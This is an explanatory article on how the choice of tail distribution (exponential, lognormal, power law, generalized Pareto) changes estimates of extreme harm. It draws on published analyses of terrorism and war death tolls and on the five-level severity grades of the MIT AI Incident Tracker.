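# How the assumed shape of the tail changes estimates of harm from AI incidents

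## Three curves that agree on ordinary incidents and disagree on extreme ones

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or helps cause harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or an automated attack shutting down a company's network. Its severity is the size of that harm, measured in dollars, deaths or exposed records, or graded on a scale. Records of AI incidents, like the older records of cyber losses, contain many small harms and very few large ones. Estimating how much harm to expect, or how bad a rare event could be, therefore requires an assumption about incidents larger than most or all of those on record, usually in the form of a mathematical curve.

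Suppose that half of the incidents in a dataset cost more than $100,000 and 5% cost more than $10 million. A lognormal curve and a power law can both match these two figures exactly, but they give different estimates for extreme incidents. The probability that the next incident costs more than $1 billion is 1 in 2,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 200 under the power law. The average cost of an incident is $5 million under the lognormal, while the power law has no finite average.

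### Terms

The exceedance probability of a size is the chance that one incident is larger than that size. In the analysts' file, it is 50% for $100,000 and 5% for $10 million. The return period of a size is 1 divided by the yearly rate of incidents above it. If 100 incidents happen each year, an average of five will exceed $10 million, so the return period for that size is about ten weeks. The tail is the part of the severity distribution above a high threshold, the size at which an analyst starts fitting a tail curve.

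Expected harm is the average severity per incident, or that average times the number of incidents a year. Either figure can be far higher than the harm in a typical incident or year. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) tabulates 442 cyber losses in professional, scientific and technical services. The median was about $50,000 and the mean $17 million, and one $4 billion loss made up more than half of the total.

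Insurers can often avoid using the plain average because most policies have a limit. *Distributions for Actuaries* (Bahnemann, 2021) defines a "limited expected value" as the average loss when every loss above the limit is counted as equal to the limit. This is the capped mean, and it is finite for every cap, even when the uncapped mean does not exist.

The mean of a quantity that cannot be negative equals the area under its exceedance curve, as the open actuarial textbook *Modeling Loss Severity* points out. The capped mean is the part of that area to the left of the cap. So if the curve falls slowly, most of the mean can come from incidents larger than any yet observed.

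### The curves and the processes behind them

The exponential curve has one parameter, its mean m:

P(severity > x) = e^(−x/m)

The exponential curve arises when harm builds up at a steady rate and the chance of stopping it never changes. For example, a faulty trading program might lose $1 million an hour while its operators have the same chance of noticing in every hour. An incident that has already cost $50 million is then exactly as likely to cost another $10 million as a new incident is to cost its first $10 million. The hazard rate is the chance, per extra dollar, that an incident that has reached size x stops there. For the exponential it is constant, at 1/m. A hazard rate that falls to zero as x grows is one sign of a heavy tail, meaning a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The lognormal and the power law both have heavy tails, so calling losses "heavy-tailed"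 does not settle which of them applies.

A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(severity > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so the ratio of the mean to the median depends only on σ. This shape arises when random factors multiply. The cost of a data leak, for example, might be the number of systems reached, times the records on each, times the cost per record, times a factor for legal trouble. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and sums of many independent random terms tend towards a normal distribution almost regardless of how each term is distributed.

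The power law, or Pareto distribution, starts at a smallest size s and has a tail index a:

P(severity > x) = (s/x)^a, for x of at least s

A Pareto curve with minimum size s and tail exponent a has a mean of a × s/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1, and an infinite mean otherwise. A tenfold increase in size always divides the exceedance probability by 10^a, whether the increase is from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion.

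One way to get a power law is to keep the trading-program story but let the harm compound. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, describes this mechanism for populations that grow exponentially and die out at a constant rate. If harm starts at s and grows at rate g, and responders stop it at rate c, the chance that it is still running at time t is e^(−ct), and its size by then is s × e^(gt). Eliminating t gives an exceedance probability of (s/x)^(c/g), a power law with tail index c/g. For example, if attacks begin with $25,000 of damage, double every hour, and have a 29% chance of being contained each hour, half are still running after two hours, at $100,000, and 5% after about 8.6 hours, at $10 million. These are the two points in the analysts' file, and the tail index is 0.5.

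Spread through a network can lead to the same number. In a branching process, each compromised machine compromises a random number of others. If the average is below one, the cascade dies out quickly. If it is exactly one, the process is critical, and the probability that the cascade's total size exceeds a given value falls as that value to the power −1/2. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (Sornette, Lippiello and Petrillo, 2026) starts from this classical result. According to *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012), the exponent holds for any critical branching process in which the number of offspring has finite variance, so most details of who infects whom do not affect it.

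The weakness of the network explanation is that it requires a system to be at its critical point. Just below that point, the curve follows the power law for a while and then drops away. Newman thinks real systems are unlikely to be at such a point by coincidence, though some may drive themselves there. In his example, a model forest, trees keep growing until a fire can cross the whole forest. However, *Self-reinforcing cascades* (2024) models beliefs or products whose intensity or quality varies as they spread, and finds power laws below the critical point too, with many different exponents.

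A network can produce a tail index below 0.5. Sornette and colleagues show that the index halves to 0.25 when the whole output of one critical stage seeds another, and halves again to 0.125 with a further stage. They mention contagion across economic sectors as a possible case. A proposed mechanism can therefore make a power law plausible without determining its exponent.

Knowing that harm grows by multiplication may not settle whether it follows a power law or a lognormal. *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* examines quantities that are repeatedly multiplied by random factors. Their distribution becomes lognormal if nothing constrains them, but it settles into a power law if the factors shrink them on average and a barrier keeps them away from zero. AI incidents plausibly combine multiplied factors, spread and some minimum cost of response, so the choice of curve has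 to rely on data.

### The same incidents under each curve

The lognormal is centred on the median of $100,000, so μ = ln 100,000 = 11.51. Only 5% of incidents exceed $10 million, which puts that size 1.645 standard deviations above the centre on a log scale. It is 100 times the median, and ln 100 is 4.605, so σ = 4.605/1.645 = 2.80. Roughly eight independent factors, each typically multiplying or dividing the cost by 2.7, would produce that much spread. The mean is $100,000 × e^(2.80²/2), which is $5 million, or about 50 times the median. A $1 billion incident is 100 times larger than a $10 million one, so it lies 3.29 standard deviations above the centre, and 0.05% of incidents exceed it.

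For the power law, a hundredfold rise in size cuts the exceedance probability tenfold, from 50% to 5%, so 100^a = 10 and a = 0.5. Setting (s/100,000)^0.5 equal to one half gives s = $25,000. The next hundredfold rise, to $1 billion, cuts the probability tenfold again, to 0.5%.

The exponential has only one parameter, so it cannot pass through both points. If we match it at the 5% point, m is $10 million/ln 20, or about $3.3 million, and the curve puts 97% of incidents above $100,000, although only half of the incidents in the file exceed that amount. If we match it at the median, the probability of an incident of at least $10 million is about 1 in 10^30, although one in 20 incidents in the file is that large. Bahnemann says this inflexibility limits the practical value of a single exponential for claim sizes, but actuaries sometimes mix several.

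| | Exponential (5% point only) | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | m = $3.3 million | median $100,000, σ = 2.80 | s = $25,000, a = 0.5 |
| Above $100,000 | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| Above $1 million | 74% | 21% | 16% |
| Above $10 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Above $100 million | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 150 | 1 in 63 |
| Above $1 billion | 1 in 10^130 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Above $10 billion | practically zero | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 630 |
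| Return period of $1 billion, at 100 incidents a year | practically never | 20 years | 2 years |
| Mean | $3.3 million | $5.0 million | infinite |
| Capped mean, $1 billion cap | $3.3 million | $4.0 million | $10 million |
| Capped mean, $10 billion cap | $3.3 million | $4.8 million | $32 million |
| Capped mean, $1 trillion cap | $3.3 million | $5.0 million | $316 million |

The two heavy-tailed curves differ slightly between the matched points. In a file of 100 incidents, the lognormal predicts 21 above $1 million and the power law predicts 16, with chance scatter of about four either way, so an analyst could hardly tell them apart with a file of that size. Formal statistical tests can distinguish them in larger files. The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence against the power law. Under that curve, a file of 200 incidents contains one above $1 billion on average, but 37% of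 such files contain none.

The curves differ widely at the bottom of the range, where the lognormal puts 31% of incidents below $25,000 and the power law puts none. This matters less than it seems, because the power law doesn't have to cover every incident. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, observe that real distributions are strictly Pareto only above a threshold, which may be very large. An analyst can apply the power law to the half of incidents above $100,000 and use another curve for the less costly half. Doing so changes none of the probabilities from $100,000 upwards and moves the capped means by less than $50,000.

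A graph with logarithmic axes shows why the two curves can agree so well over the observed range. A power law is a straight line with slope −a on such a graph. A lognormal bends downwards, but so gently when σ is large that a limited stretch looks straight, and Newman warns that many reported power laws could really be lognormals. Fackler, in *Reinventing Pareto*, measures the bend with a "local Pareto alpha", the tail index that a power law would need to match a curve's steepness at a given size. For the lognormal in the example, it is 0.28 at $100,000, 0.74 at $10 million, 1.0 at $100 million and 1.27 at $1 billion, while for the power law it stays at 0.5. So the analysts disagree about whether the line keeps bending past the last data point.

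Fackler, an actuary, reports that a lognormal fitted to ordinary insurance losses may have too light a tail and so understate the expected loss, while the Pareto often seems somewhat too heavy for very large losses. If the same held for AI incidents, the true figure in this example would lie between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, but the two data points alone don't guarantee this.

### Why a tail index of 1 is the dividing line

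The mean is the area under the exceedance curve, which can be divided into tenfold bands of size, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. Each band is ten times as wide as the one before it and, for a power law with tail index a, 10^a times lower, so its area is 10^(1−a) times the previous one. With a tail index of 2, each band adds a tenth of what the last one added, and the total converges. With a tail index of exactly 1, each band adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit. With the example's tail index of 0.5, each band adds about 3.2 times as much as the one before.

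The St. Petersburg lottery is the textbook case at the border, where the tail index is 1. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. Each possible outcome adds one dollar to the expected payoff (2^n dollars times a chance of 1 in 2^n), so the expectation is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than $20 to play, as Chen and Wang (2024) remark in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. If the house can pay at most 2^30 dollars, a little over $1 billion, the expected payoff falls to $31, and raising that cap about a thousandfold adds only $10. A cap does not limit the expectation this well when the tail index is below 1.

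Any real file of losses has a finite average, but if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, that average does not settle as data accumulate. Newman gives a rule of thumb that the largest of n incidents lies near the size whose exceedance probability is 1/n. In the power-law example, that size is $250 million for 100 incidents and $25 billion for 1,000. This one loss adds $2.5 million to the average in the smaller file and $25 million in the larger, so ten times the data gives roughly ten times the average. Under the lognormal, the largest loss adds $0.7 million and $0.6 million respectively, so the average does eventually settle, though slowly.

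The world contains a finite amount of money, so no real loss distribution can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the observed range better. They list published tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) rightly cautions that nobody can be sure an infinite-mean process generated a given dataset. In practice, "infinite" means that the average is determined by the largest possible loss, which the data do not show.

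The capped mean shows that dependence. For the power law in the example, it is the area under the curve up to the cap C, or 2 × √(s × C) − s. Raising the cap a hundredfold, from $10 billion to $1 trillion, raises the average tenfold, from $32 million to $316 million. About 97% of the $316 million comes from the area beyond $1 billion, where the file may hold no incidents. An analyst who discards losses above $10 billion, rather than counting them as $10 billion as Bahnemann's definition does, gets about $16 million instead of $32 million. For the lognormal, raising the cap from $10 billion to $1 trillion raises the average only from $4.8 million to $5.0 million.

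A cap therefore needs its own justification. A policy limit is a good one, because the insurer will pay no more than that. A physical or economic limit can be correct but too loose to be useful. Fackler suggests that most losses should stay below about 300 times the world's yearly output. If world output is about $100 trillion, that cap gives an average of $55 billion per incident, for a dataset in which half the incidents cost less than $100,000. Chen and Wang warn that bounding an infinite-mean model, or replacing its tail with a lighter one, may give varying or even misleading results.

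### One exponent under several names

Published exponents need converting before comparison because authors define them differently. The tail index is the exponent of the exceedance probability. Newman, like many physicists, quotes the exponent of the probability density, which is the probability per dollar at a given size. This exponent equals the tail index plus 1, because adding up the density over all larger sizes lowers the exponent by one. Work based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, often uses a shape parameter ξ (xi), which is 1 divided by the tail index.

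| Convention | Worked example | Mean is finite when | Tail index if the published number is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index a | 0.5 | a is above 1 | 1.5 (finite mean) |
| Density exponent, a + 1 | 1.5 | exponent is above 2 | 0.5 (infinite mean) |
| Shape parameter ξ = 1/a | 2 | ξ is below 1 | 0.67 (infinite mean) |

Newman uses α for the density exponent, while Chen and Wang use it for the tail index, so a reader can't tell from the letter alone which is meant. The Hill estimator, the classic method for estimating an exponent from the largest losses in a dataset, also has more than one definition. Chen and Wang define it to return the tail index, and Peters and colleagues define it to return 1 divided by the tail index. A reader who confuses the two would change the tail index in the worked example from 0.5 to 2, and the mean from infinite to $50,000.

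## How a tail is fitted and compared: deaths from terrorism

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) is one of the clearest published comparisons of several tails on a single set of incidents. Clauset and Woodard used the other attacks of the period to estimate the probability of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001. Their data came from the RAND-MIPT database, which lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They put the New York toll at 2,749 deaths. The next deadliest attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500 people.

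Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data before fitting, because otherwise it would have helped set the curve they used to judge it. They also treated each death toll as an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. They concede that this assumption cannot hold strictly for human conflict, but argue that it works well enough at a global scale and over decades.

### Why a straight line is not enough

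Because a power law is straight on logarithmic axes, researchers long estimated its exponent from the slope of a line fitted to such a plot. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed why this method fails and set out the procedure that Clauset and Woodard later used. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on these axes.

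The slope can also be badly wrong when the data do follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values with a tail index of 1.5 and fitted lines to two kinds of histogram. The lines gave tail indices of 0.39 and 0.19, which imply an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite. The standard errors were 0.05 or less, so an analyst would have had no warning. Lines fitted to cumulative plots gave 1.48 and 1.49, much closer to the true value. However, neighbouring points on such a plot share most of their data, so the usual regression formulas greatly understate the error.

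### From the raw record to a probability

To choose the threshold, the analyst fits a power law to the incidents above each candidate and finds the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit. The analyst keeps the threshold with the smallest such gap, which is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The gap widens if the threshold is too low, because some of the incidents don't follow the power law, or too high, because few incidents remain and chance scatter is larger. For the terrorism data, this method gives a threshold of 10 deaths, which leaves 994 attacks, or 7.5% of the record.

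The next step is to estimate the tail index by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. For n incidents of sizes x₁ to xₙ above a threshold u, the answer is

a = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

The Hill estimator of the tail index, a, is 1 divided by the average natural logarithm of the ratio of each incident's size to the threshold, counting only incidents above the threshold. An average of 0.71 gives a tail index of 1.4, which is the estimate for terrorism (Clauset and Woodard publish it as a density exponent of 2.4). If the threshold is right, the standard error is roughly a/√n, or 0.04 for 994 attacks.

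Any data set has a best-fitting power law, even if the fit is poor, so the analyst checks the fit against simulated data. A computer generates thousands of artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. The analyst repeats the fitting procedure on each one. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own best fit than the real data set does from its fit. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less, and for terrorism it was 0.40.

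A likelihood ratio then compares the power law with its rivals. For each incident, the analyst takes the logarithm of its probability density under the power law, subtracts the logarithm of its density under the rival, and adds up the differences. A positive total favours the power law, but only if it is larger than chance variation among the incidents could easily produce. One of the rivals is the stretched exponential, which above a threshold u has the form

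P(severity > x) = e^(−λ(x^β − u^β))

This is an ordinary exponential when β equals 1. If β is below 1, the tail is heavy but eventually falls faster than any power law.

Clauset and colleagues ran these comparisons on an earlier version of the database, with 9,101 attacks, and rejected the exponential. The ratio slightly favoured the lognormal over the power law, and the power law over the stretched exponential. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 78% of the time in the first comparison and 44% in the second. Clauset and Woodard therefore kept all three curves.

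The last step is to calculate a probability from the fitted curve. Under a power law with a tail index of 1.4, the chance that an attack with at least 10 deaths has at least 2,749 is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of 994 such attacks is that deadly is 1 − e^(−994/2,600), or about 32%. If the power law started at one death instead of 10, the same calculation would give 18%, but that curve predicts that only 4% of attacks kill at least 10 people, and 7.5% did.

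This single calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the tail index, so Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap. They drew events at random from the original record, allowing repeats, to make a new record of the same length, then refitted the curve and recalculated the probability. They did this 10,000 times for each curve, reported the average probability as their estimate and took a 90% interval from the spread of the results.

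### Why the three curves nearly agreed

| Curve | Threshold | Chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | fixed at 10 deaths | 0.299 | 0.203 to 0.405 |
| Power law | re-estimated in each resample | 0.347 | 0.182 to 0.669 |
| Stretched exponential | fixed at 10 deaths | 0.187 | 0.115 to 0.272 |
| Lognormal | fixed at 10 deaths | 0.112 | 0.063 to 0.172 |

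Clauset and Woodard conclude that the historical chance of an attack at least as deadly as the one in New York was 11% to 35%, so the attack was not a statistical outlier. The highest estimate is only about three times the lowest. The lognormal and the stretched exponential each have two adjustable parameters, and once fitted, both curves roughly followed the power law over the range of the data. The New York toll is only 5.5 times the Sinjar toll, so the curves had little room to diverge before reaching it.

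Uncertainty about the threshold widened the interval. In 15% of the resamples, the best threshold was only 4 or 5 deaths, and the tail index averaged 1.21 instead of 1.4. These heavier tails helped raise the upper end of the interval from 0.405 to 0.669. The estimate also depended on the database. With the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, the power law gave an estimate of 0.534, with an interval from 0.115 to 0.848, but it failed the goodness-of-fit test, perhaps because many death tolls were round numbers.

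In the forecasts for 2012 to 2021, the assumed number of attacks mattered more than the choice of curve. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 was 46% under the power law and 19% under the lognormal. The chances fell to 12% and 4% with 400 attacks a year, and rose to 94% and 64% with 10,000.

### What "not rejected" means

The p-value of 0.40 means that 40% of records drawn from the fitted power law would match their own best fit less closely than the real record did. It is not the probability that the power law is correct. A wrong curve can also pass this test if there are too few data to rule it out. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, lognormal and exponential samples of up to about 100 values typically passed as power laws.

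Passing the test may be only weak evidence for a power law. In their results for 24 real data sets, from earthquakes to book sales, the power law passed in 17, but the lognormal could be ruled out in only one of the 24. The power law had convincing support over every alternative only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*.

When tests cannot show which curve fits best, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking which one has a plausible mechanism. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) give the power law some priority because it was the only tail with published mechanisms for large terrorist attacks. This is a fairly weak reason, because researchers were still debating which of those mechanisms, if any, was correct.

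### An event already seen and one far beyond the record

The near-agreement on terrorism depended on asking about a size close to the data. Wars show what happens at sizes further from the data. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He estimated a 43% chance, per century, of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. He drew the sizes of his simulated wars from the recorded ones, so he needed no tail curve for this estimate. Simple counting gives almost the same result. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, or 52 per century, and one of the 95 was that deadly, so the chance of at least one per century is about 42%.

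Clauset also fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and found a tail index of 0.53. This curve gives a chance of about 37% per century of another war as deadly as the Second World War, close to the estimate from counting past wars. For a war ten times deadlier, it gives about 13%. No such war is on record, so counting gives zero and the 13% depends entirely on the curve. Clauset and colleagues could not distinguish a power law from a lognormal in similar data on wars, so such data may not show which curve is right.

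Physical limits can sometimes rule out part of an extrapolation. In a reply to Clauset and Woodard, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Mohler (2013) calculates that under their power law, the worst of 994 attacks would have a 5% chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than about 37,000. He asks whether attacks with knives or firearms could ever kill 10,000 people. If they couldn't, a single power law for all attacks may be the wrong model, even if it fits the smaller ones well.

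### Peaks over threshold and the generalized Pareto curve

Many studies of cyber losses use a more flexible curve than the plain power law. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a high threshold u, discards everything below it and models only the amounts by which incidents exceed it. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain the theorem behind the method. Under mild conditions, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, the excesses over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto curve:

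P(severity > x, given severity > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with a tail index of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the curve is an exponential. If ξ is negative, severity has a maximum of u + σ/|ξ|. The plain power law is the special case in which σ equals ξ × u. This form is useful because an analyst can estimate the type of tail from the data instead of assuming it.

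For a lognormal, a "sufficiently high" threshold may be very high indeed, because ξ approaches zero extremely slowly as the threshold rises. For the lognormal in the earlier dollar example, the generalized Pareto curve that best matches it around $1 billion still has a ξ of about 0.7, the same as for a power law with a tail index of 1.4. A clearly positive estimate of ξ therefore does not prove that the tail follows a power law.

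Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold. All of them involve the same trade-off, because a low threshold includes ordinary incidents that distort the tail and a high one leaves too few incidents to estimate it. Analysts often use a mean excess plot, which shows the average amount by which incidents exceed each possible threshold. If the tail follows a generalized Pareto curve with ξ below 1, this average changes in a straight line as the threshold rises, so the analyst looks for the point where the plot becomes straight. If ξ is 1 or above, the true average excess is infinite and the method is no longer justified.

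In another of the replies, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted this curve to the same terrorist attacks, again without September 11. They counted attacks with more than 10 deaths, rather than 10 or more, so their first row has 853 attacks instead of 994.

| Threshold | Attacks above it | ξ (90% interval) | Chance of an attack with 2,749 or more deaths (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 0.089 (0.031 to 0.183) |
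| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.50) | 0.01 (0 to 0.071) |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.25) | about 0 (0 to 0.002) |

Raising the threshold from 10 deaths to 100 made a plausible event look nearly impossible. Reich and Porter read the mean excess plot as showing that 10 deaths is too low a threshold for this curve and 100 is clearly high enough. They compare the problem to extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where most heavy rain comes from thunderstorms but the worst comes from tropical storms. "Are there really 853 events that are comparable to 9/11?" they ask. They also note that the plain power law's estimates changed much less with the threshold.

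Clauset and Woodard reply that a higher threshold also shrinks the sample, so a flexible curve may fit random variation in a few dozen attacks. They acknowledge that there is no clear statistical rule for reconciling models that disagree in this way. Reich and Porter's result might mean that September 11 came from a different process than the other attacks. But the result would be a poor basis for a forecast, because it assigns almost no probability to an attack that has already happened.

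Minimizing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has weaknesses too. Mohler points out that when the threshold is low, a bad fit among the largest incidents barely increases the distance, because the data and the curve both have exceedance probabilities close to zero there. For attacks with explosives, the fitted power law departed visibly from the data on the 40 to 50 deadliest. When he let the slope change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of an explosives attack on the scale of September 11 fell from 0.37 to about 0.04. However, only 43 attacks lay above that point, and he acknowledges that this may be too few.

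The rule can also err in the opposite direction, by discarding observations it should keep. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, analysed data that follow a power law exactly, for which the best choice is to keep every observation. In large samples, the rule discarded more than a quarter of the observations about a quarter of the time, and the typical error in the tail index was 37% higher than if every observation had been kept.

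These problems also affect the bootstrap intervals. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) simulated records with a known true probability and checked how often Clauset and Woodard's nominal 90% intervals contained it. The intervals did so about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. The 64% came from a set-up that imitated the real record and fixed the threshold at 10 deaths, as in the headline estimate of 0.299. Each simulated record had only 1,000 attacks, so the interval from the full record is probably more reliable than that. However, it still assumes a single type of curve. Schoenberg (2013) suggests a tapered Pareto, which starts as a power law and ends as an exponential, and thinks September 11 might be an outlier under that curve after all.

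## AI incident databases: severity recorded as five grades

The terrorism record gives a death toll for each attack, but public records of AI incidents seldom give a loss in dollars. The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead grades severity on five levels. An analyst can still fit a curve to these grades, but the levels are so wide that the result depends mostly on a few incidents in the top level.

### How incidents enter the record and get a grade

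The AI Incident Database collects news articles, legal allegations and other public documents about harm involving AI. Its editors group documents about the same event under one incident number. They include alleged near misses as well as alleged harms, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). A self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anything can count as an incident. The database held just over 750 incidents in 2024. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 in October 2025. Editors added another 148 between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

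The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade these incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version, in which the model first summarised the reports on an incident and listed the harms in them. It then rated the severity of each harm in a separate request that left out the journalists' commentary, which had led to wrong grades. The company Arcola AI now runs the system, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the tracker's size as 1,600 incidents.

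In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker replaced its 0–10 severity scale with a 1–5 scale and regraded every incident, according to *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025). At that time it covered ten types of harm, including financial loss, physical harm and loss of privacy. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13.

### What the five levels mean

MIT FutureTech, a research group, publishes the intervals behind the levels, which it also used in a survey of experts.

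| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | none, or less than $10,000 | no injuries or minor ones |
| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 deaths |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | more than 1 million deaths |

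Level 4 of the dollar scale ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Level 1 combines small losses with incidents that cost nothing.

The levels for deaths are even wider than those for dollars. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a 10 June 2026 export of the tracker containing 1,498 incidents. One incident, from 2018, harmed airplane passengers and crew and has level 4 for direct physical harm, the same level that an event that killed 900,000 people would get.

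These intervals probably apply to that export, but the evidence is indirect. The export has the same ten types of harm as the published scale, and MIT FutureTech credits the scale partly to Mylius, who developed the tracker's grading tool. However, Giudici and colleagues do not give dollar intervals for their data, and the export's ratings run from 0 to 5, while the published scale has no level 0.

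An analyst also has to fit each type of harm separately, because Mylius does not treat the same level as equivalent across categories. Pooling the highest level of every incident would therefore mix units. For some types, such as harm to democratic norms, the definitions are purely verbal, so there are no numerical sizes to fit a curve to.

### Fitting a curve to levels

With exact losses, maximum likelihood uses the curve's density at each loss. With graded data, each incident instead contributes the probability that its loss lies in the interval for its level. For level 3 this is

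P(level 3) = P(severity > $1 million) − P(severity > $100 million)

The rest of the fit is the same as for exact losses, and only the formula for the exceedance probability differs between the three curves.

Level 1 needs special treatment because a lognormal or a power law gives no probability to a loss of exactly zero. The simplest solution is to set the threshold at $10,000, leave out level 1 and divide each remaining probability by P(severity > $10,000). An analyst also has to close the gap between levels 4 and 5, either by extending level 4 up to $100 billion or by starting level 5 at $10 billion, depending on where the grader would have put a $50 billion loss.

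The boundaries at $10,000, $1 million and $100 million are each 100 times the one before. Under a power law, the share of incidents above one boundary that also exceed the next is therefore constant, at 100^(−a). If 37% of the losses above $10,000 exceed $1 million, then 37% of those exceed $100 million. Under a lognormal, the share shrinks at each boundary. Under an exponential with the same 37% at the first step, only about 1 in 10^43 of the losses above $1 million would exceed $100 million.

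Four levels above $10,000 give only three independent proportions. Fitting the lognormal's two parameters uses two of them, which leaves one to test the fit. The analyst also can't use most of the tools for choosing a threshold, because the only candidates are the boundaries of the levels, and tools such as the mean excess plot require actual losses.

### What the June 2026 export implies

For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues report 1,166 incidents at level 1 and ten at level 5. The other 322 incidents must lie at levels 0, 2, 3 or 4. They do not give those counts, but one of their summary scores, called AIH, limits the possibilities. On their scale of six ratings, it works out as

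AIH = (2 × average rating + 1) / 12

The AIH score for direct financial harm is 0.3063, which implies an average rating of 1.338 and a total of about 2,004 points over the 1,498 incidents. The 1,166 incidents at level 1 contribute 1,166 points and the 10 at level 5 contribute 50, which leaves about 788 points for the other 322 incidents. Ratings of 0 seem to be rare. If none of the 322 has a rating of 0, between 72 and 144 of them are at level 3 or 4, and between 178 and 250 are at level 2.

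These figures allow a rough, illustrative fit if the severity levels are taken literally. At most 332 incidents cost more than $10,000, and ten of those cost more than $100 billion. In a power law through these two points, the probability of exceeding a given cost falls by a factor of 33.2 when that cost rises ten-million-fold, so the tail index is log₁₀(33.2)/7, or about 0.22.

| Level | Incidents in the export | Power law with tail index 0.22 |
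|---|---|---|
| 2 | 178 to 250 | 210 |
| 3 and 4 together | 72 to 144 | 112 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total points at levels 2 to 4 | 788 | 791 |

The power law through the two points agrees surprisingly well with the total, which was not used to fit it. An exponential through the same points does not fit the data. Its mean would be about $29 billion, so it would put almost no incidents at level 2, where the export has at least 178.

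The lognormal is harder to judge because the whole file includes incidents that cost nothing, so fitting to all of it isn't a fair test. A lognormal fitted that way through the two points gives 842 points at levels 2 to 4, well above 788. Above $10,000, a lognormal with a large enough σ would match the counts about as well as the power law.

The lower levels alone also suggest that the number of incidents falls slowly as losses grow. Between 82 and 154 incidents cost more than $1 million, so a tail index between 0.17 and 0.30 matches the drop in incidents between the $10,000 and $1 million thresholds. An index this low does not establish that the mean is infinite, because the lognormal in the earlier dollar example had a local tail index of 0.28 at $100,000 and a finite mean of $5 million.

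### Ten losses of $100 billion?

Ten direct losses of at least $100 billion each would total at least $1 trillion, around 1% of the world's yearly output. The published definition of level 5 for financial loss begins with "economic collapse". Giudici and colleagues do not name the ten incidents, but very probably none of them caused a direct loss of $100 billion. A grader might, for example, have counted a fall in share prices, or an amount that someone claimed or merely risked, as a direct loss.

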